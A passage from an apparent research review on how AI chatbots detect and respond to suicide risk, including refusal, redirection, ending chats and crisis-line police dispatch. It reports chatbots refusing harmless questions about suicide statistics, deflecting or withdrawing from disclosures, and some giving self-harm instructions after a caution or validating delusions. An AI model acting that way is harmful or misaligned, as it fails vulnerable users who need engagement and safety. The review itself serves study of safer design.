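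Elbarbary and colleagues found a similar weakness in the middle of the range across several studies of older chatbots. In one study, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated cases of military veterans. Compared with mental health professionals, the models underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospitalizing every veteran.

Models assess risk better when someone has set out the facts in an orderly way, which a person in crisis rarely does. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) turned 52 people's past experiences of suicidality or self-harm into short case descriptions. GPT-4's severity ratings matched the people's own in 80% of cases, and Claude 3 Sonnet's did in 78%.

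### Hints and jokes

Many people hint at suicidal thoughts instead of stating them. In a 2025 pilot study, Keskin gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 60 short statements that a clinician had checked. Gemini generally responded more urgently as the danger rose. But when a user mentioned wondering about death, without saying how or when it would happen, Gemini replied with a long account of the biology and customs of dying. One miss in a small pilot is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows how a model can answer a question literally and miss a possible risk to the person asking.

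*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026), a study of eight models, suggests that this kind of failure is common. It found that risky replies to suicidal disclosures came mainly from inattention to the disclosure. Telling the models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts did not reliably make their replies safer, so better detection is only part of the remedy.

*VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of indirect language, with 10,003 messages based mostly on posts from Singapore. Some use local references or youth slang, such as "barcode" for self-harm scars. Six practitioners labelled the same 30 messages for what the writer meant, why they wrote it and how to respond. On average, a pair of clinicians agreed on only about 55% of the labels either had chosen, and a pair of peer-support workers agreed on about 51%.

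The researchers then built software that imitated each practitioner's judgements and used it to set standards for five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When the standard was to offer emotional support, the models did so at least 90% of the time. When it was to ask a clarifying question, they did so 60% to 82.5% of the time. These figures are rough because other language models scored the replies, but the gap matters because asking a question is the easiest way to double-check a judgement. The experts who helped design the test particularly recommended asking one when a single message was unclear.

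There is much less evidence about over-flagging. All the posts in Krishnan and colleagues' study came from a suicide forum, so the study could not measure how often the tools would flag a joke in an ordinary chat. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes a detector that uses a language model to assess whether a threat is credible. In its sample output, the model correctly labels a user's remark about homework as exaggeration, but one example does not show how well the detector handles dark humour in general. Developers may also intend a tool to flag fiction, as Anthropic does with its classifier.

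Over-flagging could do the most harm to people with long-standing suicidal thoughts, because a sentence that would be alarming from most people may describe an ordinary day for them. Ash can show its crisis banner when a user mentions suicidal thoughts that are past or not urgent, even if the chatbot rightly continues the conversation. A banner is a small nuisance, but if each mention led to a message to a relative, the user would soon stop mentioning these thoughts.

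Some safety tests hardly penalise false alarms. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians used a set of rules to rate chatbots' behaviour in 90 simulated conversations. They agreed with one another fairly well (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model applying the same rules agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The rules class a missed sign of risk as having high potential for harm and a false alarm as having low potential. That is reasonable for a chatbot that can only talk. But if flags can lead to a police visit, a company that trained its detector to score well on this test would be ignoring much of the harm the detector could do.

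### Users who are not typical

Some users are harder to understand because they do not mean what most people would mean by the same words. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) describes this problem. A language model learns from text which words are likely to follow others, so it tends to treat a message as if a typical person had written it and to give a reply that would suit a typical reader. Psychiatric patients are more likely than others to mean something unusual or to understand the reply in an unusual way.

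Their main example is a man with paranoid schizophrenia who writes that a cartel is after him and asks what to do. Most people who wrote this would really be in danger, so the typical reply is advice to call the police or hide, but for him that advice confirms the delusion. The user can also misunderstand the reply. Most people would take "do everyone a favour, please" as a mild request, but a paranoid reader could take it as an instruction to kill himself.

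The same problem affects the detection of suicide risk. An autistic user might describe a suicide plan so flatly that it sounds like research, while someone from a tradition in which people talk to their dead relatives might sound psychotic. Adjusting the software to catch the first user could make it more likely to flag the second. In the cartel case, a model that treated such claims as delusions would fail the rare user whom a cartel really was pursuing.

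Garcia and colleagues doubt that better fact-checking would solve this. Even if a chatbot could identify a false belief, it would still have to choose whether to acknowledge it, challenge it or change the subject. Psychiatrists make that choice partly from tone and behaviour, which text does not convey. Garcia and colleagues think special training and careful instructions can reduce the problem but never remove it, so they propose approving such systems in stages that regulators or clinics could reverse.

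Their argument relies on invented patients, and they did not test how often models make these mistakes. Clinicians also misread unusual people. A chatbot can ask what the user means before settling on the most common meaning, but it will only ask if it detects that the message is ambiguous, and an atypical message may look clear.

### What long conversations add

A chatbot may have one advantage over a psychiatrist who has an hour with a stranger in an emergency department. It may have months of the user's messages, including some the user would never show anyone else. It could use them to compare the user with their own past instead of with the average person, which would help it assess people whose speech is atypical or who have long had suicidal thoughts.

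Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the safety classifier detected nothing, because no message mentioned suicide. The chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources. A clinician meeting this person for the first time, like the classifier, would have missed the risk.

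People at high risk may also leave more evidence. In Thomas and colleagues' sample, those at very high risk had sent a median of 370 messages, compared with 74 for those at low risk. Mixtral still missed most of the very-high-risk group, but the system gave it only a few short excerpts at a time. Newer models can read far more at once.

The private code is a single case reported by the company that makes the chatbot, and none of these studies shows that a longer history predicts suicide attempts. More text also gives a model more to misinterpret, since an old joke or a bad week last spring could make a harmless message look sinister. Models tend to become less reliable in long conversations, so a model with more evidence may interpret it less accurately.

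Collecting the evidence is itself intrusive. A company cannot know in advance who will become suicidal, so it would have to keep and analyse everyone's history. In the illustration, it would analyse a million people's private conversations to find 900 of the people in danger. According to the legal analysis published with Keskin's pilot, Washington State's health privacy law already covers information that an algorithm infers about someone's health, which would include a label such as "imminent suicide risk".

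A stored risk score can also affect whether people believe the user. Madeira and colleagues describe clinicians implicitly disregarding a patient's report of worsening suicidal thoughts because an AI system has rated the risk as low. Conversely, a high score could make a truthful denial look like concealment. In both cases, the software's guess would outweigh the person's own account, which is usually the best evidence. If users learn that every message affects a score, some will write less honestly, which makes the history less useful.

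The argument for using long chat histories is strongest when they help the chatbot understand the user, and the user can see and delete what it remembers. The argument is much weaker when the histories feed a hidden score that can trigger an outside alert. A company would first need to show that such a score identifies more people in danger, or raises fewer false alarms, than a direct question does. Both uses can draw on the same stored messages, so users would also need enforceable limits on who could read them and for what purpose.

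## Refusing, redirecting and ending the conversation

After software flags a user, rightly or wrongly, the chatbot still has to reply. Suppose a man writes that he wants to die and asks how to do it. The chatbot can withhold the method, give him a helpline number, or tell him that it doesn't discuss suicide. It can also end the conversation, or the company can close his account. These responses take different things away from him, though people often call them all "refusal". Withholding the method deprives him only of information that could kill him. Giving him a helpline number takes nothing away unless it replaces the rest of the reply. Refusing to discuss suicide, ending the conversation or closing his account deprives him of someone or something to talk to, and needs a much better reason.

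### Withholding dangerous information

The case for withholding information about methods comes from research on access to means. Many suicidal crises are short, and people who cannot use the method they had in mind often do not switch to another. Sri Lanka restricted the most toxic farm chemicals in the 1990s, and its overall suicide rate roughly halved between 1996 and 2005. In 1978 the American researcher Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide at one site. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, many of them decades later.

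Those findings concern physical access, but a chatbot controls only information. The closest evidence on information comes from Vienna, where newspapers agreed in 1987 to stop reporting one kind of suicide in dramatic detail. Such suicides and attempts fell by more than 80% within months. There was no comparison city, and the earlier coverage had mostly been dramatic rather than instructional, so the drop supports withholding information about methods but doesn't prove that this works in a chat.

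A determined user can look elsewhere after a refusal, but the delay may be enough for the crisis to ease. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself, says in Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025) that small practical details feel urgent in that state, and people do not realise that the feeling will probably weaken within days or even hours. She wants chatbots to block requests about methods every time. This would also restrict novelists, researchers and worried relatives, but they can usually manage without the dangerous part of an answer.

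Models have not always withheld instructions for self-harm. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 2,044 messages from public mental health datasets, three times each, and used GPT-4o mini to score the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). On messages about self-harm, 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies scored 1, compared with 1.2% of GPT-5 nano's. Many of Grok's harmful replies opened with a caution and then gave the instructions anyway. The scores are approximate, since GPT-4o mini was also one of the models tested, and its scores were within one point of the human raters' on 84% of a sample.

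All five models had trouble with indirect requests. One user had drafted a farewell letter and asked what else to do "before I'm gone". GPT-4o mini interpreted this as a resignation and gave the user a checklist that included returning the company laptop. A rule against giving out methods doesn't help if the model misunderstands the request.

A chatbot can also help someone put anything they might use to harm themselves out of easy reach, which clinicians do as part of safety planning. This step has better evidence behind it than almost anything else a chatbot can suggest. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna gave this kind of advice in 97% of its replies after a user had declined outside help, compared with 2% for Claude Sonnet 5.

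### Redirecting to a helpline

A referral makes sense because a person can do things that a chatbot cannot, such as stay on the line, judge a tone of voice or arrange for someone to come over. Helplines also seem to reduce immediate risk for callers. However, Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them the number. The number is still worth including because it is easy to display, but most users will need something else as well.

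For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues asked 53 American adults to describe a time they had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One respondent got frustrated because "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep. Giving someone a phone number does not address two of the reasons respondents gave for choosing a chatbot. About a third feared that people would judge them, and about a quarter did not want to be a burden.

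Yet 60% of the respondents took a constructive step after the conversation: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" until they could phone their therapist in the morning. The respondents had volunteered through a mental health charity, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described, so the survey probably missed people whom a chatbot had failed badly. Only four respondents had been actively suicidal at the time. The survey may also have missed people who called a helpline straight away and had no chatbot experience to report.

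Other people who have been suicidal want chatbots to redirect them, as long as they are sent to someone they trust. NPR reported on focus groups that Whiteside and her colleagues held with members of peer support groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. The participants liked the idea of naming, while thinking clearly, someone they could reach when the thoughts became overwhelming. They already had support and knew its value. Whiteside wants chatbots to consistently point users toward trusted people and crisis lines, and to do so more firmly as distress rises.

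The wording and timing of the redirect also matter. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which draws on surveys and interviews with users and mental health professionals, treats a refusal as a sequence that begins with the user's expectations and continues through the wording, the referral and what the user does next. A test that checks only whether a helpline number appeared would miss most of that sequence.

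A referral can also interrupt a useful exercise. In prolonged exposure therapy, a patient deliberately revisits a traumatic memory to learn that the distress is bearable. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports 274 cases in which models inappropriately inserted crisis lines or emergency advice into such exercises. Gemini accounted for 139 of them and Claude Sonnet for 2, so safety training does not inevitably cause these interruptions.

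One solution is to keep the referral separate from the reply. In the mental health app Ash, a classifier shows crisis resources while the chatbot continues the conversation. Stamatis and colleagues report that, in their audit, the resources appeared in every conversation where clinicians confirmed a suicide risk, but not in three conversations about self-harm without suicidal intent.

### Declining to talk about suicide

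A company might tell its model to avoid discussing suicide because the model could say something harmful, or because the discussion might encourage suicide. There is little support for the worry about encouragement. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, cite a review that found that asking patients about suicide does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. It is more reasonable to worry about a harmful reply, but the company has to weigh that risk against the harm of an evasive one.

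Some chatbots have avoided answering even very safe questions about suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which Gemini would not directly say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. ChatGPT would not directly answer a question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, although withholding that answer makes no one safer.

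A chatbot can also avoid a disclosure politely. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini often responded with a version of "I can't provide the help you need" and a suggestion to see a professional. Such replies typically scored in the middle of the scale, as did about 27% of GPT-4o mini's replies to suicidal messages and 0.35% of GPT-5 nano's. These polite refusals did no direct damage, but someone who had just confided in the chatbot learned that it was the wrong place to do so.

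Judd and colleagues measured this kind of retreat over whole conversations. They recruited 43 American therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each client message revealed one risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. After each of the model's 829 replies, the therapist recorded whether it recognised the danger, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek help, named a specific service, and invited the client to say more.

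OLMo nearly always showed empathy and advised seeking help. It named a specific service in 41% of replies and invited the client to continue in only 14%. It had an estimated 85% chance of acknowledging the risk when the client's first message mentioned past self-harm, but only a 27% chance when the message mentioned past suicidal thoughts.

The model's invitations to say more became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start to 0.8% by the seventh message. Judd and colleagues call this withdrawal and warn that users may experience it as rejection. It is milder than ending a chat, because the client could still type. The cause is unclear, because each new message both added a risk factor and made the conversation longer, and there were no equally long conversations without risk factors to compare.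 The model may stop inviting people to say more as any conversation lengthens, but a user who is opening up would get the same cold reply whatever the cause.

### Why models refuse people who only want to talk

Goel and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity. Earlier researchers had found that a particular pattern, which they call a refusal direction, appears there when a model refuses a harmful request. Goel's team located this pattern using ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide. When they then gave the models posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the same pattern predicted which posts the models would refuse. The models seem to process some of these disclosures much as they process requests for something dangerous.

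The problem was concentrated in a few models. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused or deflected 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B refused or deflected 10% to 19%. Most of the other six models almost never refused.

To stop the refusals, the researchers suppressed the pattern in the two models that refused most. Outright refusals almost disappeared, but the replies got worse. On a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals, the share of replies with at least one fault, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information, rose from 45% to 71% for Phi and from 48% to 72% for Llama. Both models also became less likely to mention the risk of suicide or self-harm.

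A written protocol worked much better. Clinicians on the team wrote instructions for acknowledging a disclosure, checking on immediate safety and helping the person find support, and varied them by level of concern. The protocol reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons across the eight models and three datasets, and reduced refusals among the models that had refused most. When the researchers artificially restored part of Phi's tendency to refuse, its replies were still far less faulty than without the protocol.

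Another language model scored these replies using a checklist that the same research group had adapted, so the protocol and the checklist may reflect the same assumptions about what makes a good reply. The posts were single messages, and nobody knows how their writers would have reacted to the replies. Still, the study suggests that companies have options between a model that refuses and one that replies without restrictions.

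### What current chatbots do when a user says no

Nepal and colleagues tested newer and larger models. When a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, all 17 chatbots recommended outside help, nearly always in their first reply. The table shows how six of them behaved after the user turned that help down.

| Chatbot | Offered to keep talking | Asked about safety | Urged outside help | Advised limiting access to means |
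|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 5% | 100% | 6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | 11% | 97% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 97% | 83% | 65% |
| ChatGPT default model | 100% | 98% | 43% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 29% |

The figures are shares of replies, rounded to whole numbers. They are not perfectly comparable, because the simulated user stopped declining once a chatbot dropped the referral. Claude usually contributed one reply per conversation, while Gemini 3.8 Flash often contributed ten.

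Gemini 3.8 Flash comes closest to pure redirection. It hardly ever offered to keep talking and seldom asked whether the user was safe. GPT-6 Sol did all four things in most of its replies, which shows that a chatbot can keep recommending help without turning the user away. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the referral at the first "no", but in 76% of conversations it raised outside help again after the user had changed the subject. Waiting for a better moment may annoy people less than repeating the referral, though nobody has tested which approach leads more of them to get help.

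### Closing the conversation or the account

Companies have ordinary reasons to end a chat or close an account, such as abuse, fraud or a user who is too young, but a disclosure of suicidal thoughts is not one of them. In 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, but told them not to do so if the user might be at imminent risk. When clinicians pass someone on, they try to arrange what Saltz and Leibowicz call a "warm handoff", in which one helper introduces the person directly to the next. For adolescents with depression and anxiety, this has worked significantly better than an electronic referral.

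The best argument for closing a conversation is that the software has become dangerous, for example because it keeps endorsing a user's plan. That is a reason to stop the faulty model, but the company could still move the user to a more reliable one or to a person.

Psychiatry has a history of ending contact in the name of safety. Seclusion is the most literal example, since it protected the ward by leaving the patient alone. The exclusion of "difficult" patients is closer to an AI ending a conversation. In 1988 the British psychiatrists Glyn Lewis and Louis Appleby showed that colleagues who read the same case were more likely to see the patient as manipulative and less deserving of care if the description mentioned a diagnosis of personality disorder. Many people with that diagnosis are repeatedly suicidal, and services often turned them away on the grounds that attention would make them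 worse. In 2003 the National Institute for Mental Health in England published guidance titled *Personality Disorder: No Longer a Diagnosis of Exclusion*.

### No-suicide contracts

Clinicians have also made patients promise to stay safe. In 1973 Robert Drye and colleagues proposed asking suicidal patients to say aloud that they would not kill themselves, and then to describe how it felt to say so. This was meant to help clinicians assess risk, since a patient's hesitation could be a warning sign. The exercise soon became a "no-suicide contract", often written and signed, which some clinicians relied on when deciding whether a patient could go home.

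No-suicide contracts became common without good evidence that they prevented suicide. When Jerome Kroll surveyed psychiatrists in Minnesota in 2000, 57% used them. Of those, 41% had had a patient who died by suicide or made a serious attempt after agreeing to one. This shows that a promise is weak evidence of safety. It does not show that contracts cause harm, because clinicians ask for them mostly when they are already worried.

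Craig Bryan and colleagues (2017) later randomly assigned 97 American soldiers who had sought urgent mental health care to either a contract or a crisis response plan. The plan was a short list of the soldier's own warning signs, coping steps and people to call. Over six months, an estimated 19% of the contract group attempted suicide, compared with 5% of those with a plan. There were only eight attempts in all, so the true difference could be much smaller. The result still fits common sense, since a contract only rules out an action and doesn't offer an alternative.

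A chatbot asks for a no-suicide contract whenever it demands "promise me you'll be safe tonight" or makes the user confirm that they are not in danger before continuing. A suicidal user quickly learns which answer keeps the conversation open. The company then knows less about the user than before, although it has a reassuring record, as the clinician once had a signed contract.

Some evidence also supports staying in touch with people who refuse help. Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom reported in 2001 on 843 patients who had turned down or dropped out of care after a hospital stay for depression or suicidal thoughts. Over five years, half of them received short, friendly letters with no requests in them. In the first two years, fewer people died by suicide in this group than in the group that got no letters. Later trials of similar messages have had mixed results.

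None of these comparisons is exact. A secluded patient cannot leave the room, while a user whose chat has closed can phone a friend or open another app. A clinic that turns someone away is withholding treatment, which a general chatbot was never qualified to provide. A clinician who stops seeing a patient has a professional duty to give notice and arrange other care. The letters came from people the patients had met. The comparisons still support a narrower point, that being turned away after a disclosure, by a person or a chatbot, may teach someone to keep quiet next time.

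### When talking makes things worse

Keeping the conversation open has dangers too. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, had six AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, act as therapists for 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems. Over 369 sessions, they found cases in which the AI validated a patient's delusions or failed to calm a suicidal crisis. The patients were themselves language models, so no one knows how often this would happen to real people. Steenstra and colleagues also point out that harm in therapy often builds up over many exchanges, none of which looks alarming by itself, so a test of single replies will not detect it.

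Dependence can build up in the same way. A lonely user who finds a chatbot patient and available at three in the morning may stop reaching out to people who are harder to talk to. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a chatbot's memory can deepen this kind of pseudo-relationship and carry a delusion from one conversation into the next. Claude Opus 5, one of the chatbots that soon stopped making referrals in the tests by Nepal and colleagues, told the simulated user, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." No company can guarantee that, since a usage limit or an outage could end the conversation at any time.

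These are good reasons to change what the chatbot says and to discourage heavy use before a crisis, but weaker reasons to cut someone off during one. Dependence develops over weeks, and the more a user depends on a chatbot, the more a sudden ending is likely to hurt. A company that wants to reduce dependence can announce limits in calmer periods and introduce them gradually.

Delusions are harder, because the conversation may strengthen the belief. If a woman writes that her neighbours are poisoning her, a chatbot that discusses the evidence with her for hours may make things worse even if it disagrees with her. It can stop debating the poisoning and still respond to her fear, ask whether she has eaten or slept, and help her contact someone she trusts. If the chatbot keeps slipping back into agreeing with her, it should end the conversation, and the company needs to direct her to other help.

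### Refusing the request and staying with the person

The man who asked how to die could get a reply like this: "I won't help with ways to die, and asking again won't change that. You can still tell me what happened tonight. Are you thinking of acting on this now? If there's something near you that you might use, could you put it out of reach or ask someone to take it? I'm software, so I'd also like to help you find a person. If you don't want to ring a helpline, what puts you off?"

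The refusal is brief and covers only the method. In the reply, the chatbot asks directly about immediate danger and tries to make the surroundings safer. It doesn't ask for a promise or make the conversation conditional on a phone call. In practice, a chatbot should probably spread the questions over several messages, because someone in crisis may not be able to deal with four at once. If an attempt seems close, Whiteside suggests that the chatbot say something like "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes", connect the person to a crisis line and keep offering calming steps during the call.

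No trial has shown that this reply saves more lives than a helpline number alone. Each of its steps has some evidence behind it, though, and the chatbots tested hardly ever asked its last question. The man might answer that he is afraid the helpline will send the police. Repeating the number would not address that fear. The chatbot could explain that helplines differ on this, help him find out what a particular one does before he calls, or help him write a text to a friend.

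## Sending responders and alerting others without consent

Whether a helpline will send the police depends on which one a person calls. The 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the American national network, requires its counsellors to send emergency responders in some cases even if the caller refuses. Sending police or medical responders to someone who has not agreed to it is known as non-consensual dispatch, though many crisis lines call it "active rescue". Crisis lines are the closest human precedent for a chatbot company that might do the same, because their counsellors also judge danger at a distance and usually know only what the person tells them.

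### How the American lifeline decides

The 988 Lifeline network has more than 200 local centres. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) counts over 23 million calls, texts and chats since the number launched in July 2022. Every centre has to follow 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024).

The counsellor asks everyone whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have harmed themselves today. A supplemental guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a text conversation. If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor asks about their desire to die, intent, capability, and "buffers", such as people who could help. If they have harmed themselves, the counsellor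 finds out whether a suicide attempt is under way.

The person is at "imminent risk" if the counsellor believes they are likely to kill or seriously harm themselves very soon unless someone acts. Even then, the counsellor must first try to involve the person in their own safety and use the least invasive step that would work, such as a safety plan, a friend who comes over, or a visit from a mobile crisis team, which consists mainly of mental health workers. If the person still cannot or will not act, or if an attempt is under way, the counsellor must request emergency services "with or without" consent.

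The centre must then confirm that the responders reached the person. A supervisor reviews every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours, and records on a form whether staff sought consent, tried all other options and checked for an advance directive. Counsellors can reach a supervisor at any hour, but the policy only recommends that they get approval before a dispatch.

These rules exist partly because centres once did too little. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listened in on 33 calls to American crisis lines in which a suicide attempt was under way. The centres were known to have sent help in six cases, and eight other callers changed their minds. In the remaining 19 calls, the researchers observed no reduction in the danger.

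Critics think the rules have changed less than the wording. When the network dropped the term "active rescue" in December 2022, a former crisis line director, Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that the new policy worked in much the same way. The definition of imminent risk also leaves a lot to the counsellor's judgement. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal*, a paper for the network's administrator, concedes that nobody has defined the "very short time frame" in that definition. Drapeau cites figures from 2007 showing that one centre sent responders on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. Their callers may have differed, but a gap this large suggests that a caller's chance of a police visit depended partly on which centre answered.

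### How often responders come, and how often callers agree

The most detailed study is *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016), which uses the network's name at the time. At eight centres, 132 counsellors filled in a form after each call from someone they judged to be at imminent risk. They reported on 491 calls, including 99 made during a suicide attempt.

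| What happened | All imminent-risk calls | Attempt under way |
|---|---|---|
| Risk fell enough that no emergency services were needed | 39.1% | 10.1% |
| Emergency services sent with the caller's agreement | 19.1% | 30.3% |
| Emergency services sent without it | 24.6% | 47.5% |
| Risk remained, but the counsellor relied on other steps or recorded none | 17.5% | 13.1% |

On two calls, counsellors recorded both kinds of dispatch, so the first column adds up to slightly more than 100%. The 39.1% is the most encouraging figure, because counsellors had considered those callers to be in immediate danger and then made them safer by talking with them.

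The study also shows that non-consensual dispatch often depends on prediction. Counsellors sent emergency services without agreement on 121 calls. In 74 of these, about three in five, they had not recorded an attempt under way, so they were acting on what they expected the person to do.

Whether a counsellor intervenes without consent may depend on the counsellor as well as the caller. Volunteers did so on 43% of their imminent-risk calls, compared with 24% for paid staff. Counsellors intervened without consent on 54% of calls in which the caller engaged little with them, and on 18% of those in which the caller engaged well. Some callers may have engaged poorly because they were already very ill or intoxicated, so the figures do not prove that better conversation prevents dispatch. The figures also come only from counsellors' reports of their own work, not from callers.

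Later figures cover far more calls in less detail. Between 2019 and 2023, the centres in Drapeau's main dataset answered 1,968,317 calls and sent emergency services for 2.0% of them. About a quarter of calls involving imminent risk led to a dispatch with consent, and another quarter to a dispatch without it. Overall, about 0.8% of calls led to a non-consensual dispatch. NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025), a survey of state mental health agencies, reports that 988 centres answered 4.67 million contacts in the 2024 fiscal year. If the 0.8% rate applied to all of those contacts, there would be roughly 39,000 non-consensual dispatches a year.

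That number is rough because centres chose whether to report, used different definitions and sometimes sent in conflicting figures for the same month. Some of the agreements counted as voluntary were also less free than the word suggests. The network's guide defines a dispatch as voluntary only if the person agreed without coercion, but a caller who learns that responders are coming either way may agree just to keep some control.

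Critics suspect that the official figure of "less than 2%" is too low. The network's administrator and the federal agency that funds it refused to give Mad in America the underlying data. Some critics cite a 2022 survey in which states reported that an average of 3.6% of crisis calls led to a police dispatch, but that survey included many centres outside the 988 network. By 2024, the average in NRI's data had fallen to 1.4% for police and 1.2% for ambulances. These figures are compatible with the official one but cannot confirm it, because they also mix 988 with other lines.

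### Finding the caller

Counsellors need an address to send responders. If a caller won't give one, the centre can pass the phone number to the local 911 emergency centre, which can ask the phone company to locate the device. This takes time and can fail. Responders could not find the person in about one in seven of the dispatches in Drapeau's main dataset.

Phone companies already use callers' locations in a limited way. Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, reports that the major wireless carriers met a January 2025 target for routing 988 calls by the caller's rough location, so that someone with an out-of-state number reaches a nearby centre. Texts should follow by April 2027. The routing does not show the counsellor where the caller is.

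Supporters and opponents disagree about whether crisis lines should receive callers' precise locations, as 911 centres do automatically. Supporters say that minutes matter when someone has already attempted suicide and can no longer say where they are. Opponents say that the network advertises itself as private and confidential, and that people will stop calling if they know a counsellor can find them. Both arguments are plausible. The failed searches show that the first problem is real, but call data can't measure the second because it doesn't include people who never call.

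*Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, a study of helpline staff, found that the helplines informed emergency responders if the young person had shared their details. A caller who feared a police visit could therefore choose to talk anonymously.

Chatbot users have less control over their anonymity and may also be harder to find. The company often has a user's email address, payment details and approximate location from their internet connection. These are enough to identify many users, but not to locate them during a crisis. An officer sent to a billing address might find only a former partner or a parent.

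### Callers who don't want the police

In 2024 Trans Lifeline, an American peer support line run by and for transgender people, published *The Problem with 988*, a long critique by Leigh, Latty and colleagues. It draws on 210 survey responses and interviews with 26 people who had been through mental health crises. Of the 75 respondents who said they were unlikely to contact a hotline again, 66 said one reason was that they did not want to deal with emergency responders, including police.

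One interviewee did not know the hotline had sent someone until she heard sirens while still on the phone. Another said she always tells counsellors she is not a danger to herself, even when she is actively suicidal, so that they won't call the police. She also tries to sound troubled enough that they don't hang up. If many callers hide their risk like this, the possibility of dispatch makes counsellors' assessments less reliable, because the people most at risk have the strongest reason to hide it.

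The survey does not show how common such experiences are. Half of the respondents were transgender and more than half were people of colour, and both groups have particular reasons to fear the police. Trans Lifeline also has a stake in the argument, because it does not send responders without consent and lines outside the 988 network cannot receive 988 funding. But many people outside this sample share the fear. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, cited by Drapeau, 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement and 40% that they would be forced into hospital.

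The fear has some basis. Leigh and colleagues cite estimates that American police are 16 times more likely to kill someone they perceive as mentally ill than other people, and that at least a quarter of the people they kill appear to have a mental illness. These estimates are crude because police records rarely include a diagnosis. They also cover every kind of police encounter, and most visits to suicidal people end without violence. Leigh and colleagues also cite research in which 911 operators who overstated the risk led officers to approach more aggressively.

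Mobile crisis teams can provide help without police. According to NRI, American states had about 2,000 teams in 2024. In the states that kept figures, the teams resolved an average of 64% of crises at the first visit, and 4.8% of visits ended in police involvement or an arrest. The teams may get the calmer cases, so it would not be fair to compare these figures with those for police responses. Many places have no team, or none at night.

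Some lines limit dispatch more strictly. In Britain and Ireland, the Samaritans have long held that callers keep the right to make their own decisions, including about ending their lives. Their exceptions include calling an ambulance for someone who no longer seems able to make rational decisions. This is similar to Dawson and Szmukler's proposal that legal emergency powers depend on lost capacity instead of danger. Nobody has compared deaths among callers to lines with and without non-consensual dispatch. Such a study would be hard because many callers are anonymous and people choose the line they trust.

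### The case for sending help anyway

In a public statement on police involvement, 988 Lifeline (2024) argued that its primary mission is to prevent suicide among the people who use it, so it must act when someone has attempted suicide or is about to. A person in the middle of an attempt may become unconscious within minutes, and a counsellor on the phone cannot give medical treatment. Interrupting an attempt can also have a lasting benefit, since most of the people Richard Seiden traced after interrupted attempts did not go on to die by suicide.

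Supporters of dispatch sometimes cite research that doesn't test it. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers, on average about two weeks after their calls. About 88% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves. That is good evidence that callers value the conversation, but counsellors did not invite callers to take part if they had needed emergency services. Similarly, all nine phone-line studies found by the review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reported less suicidal distress after the call.

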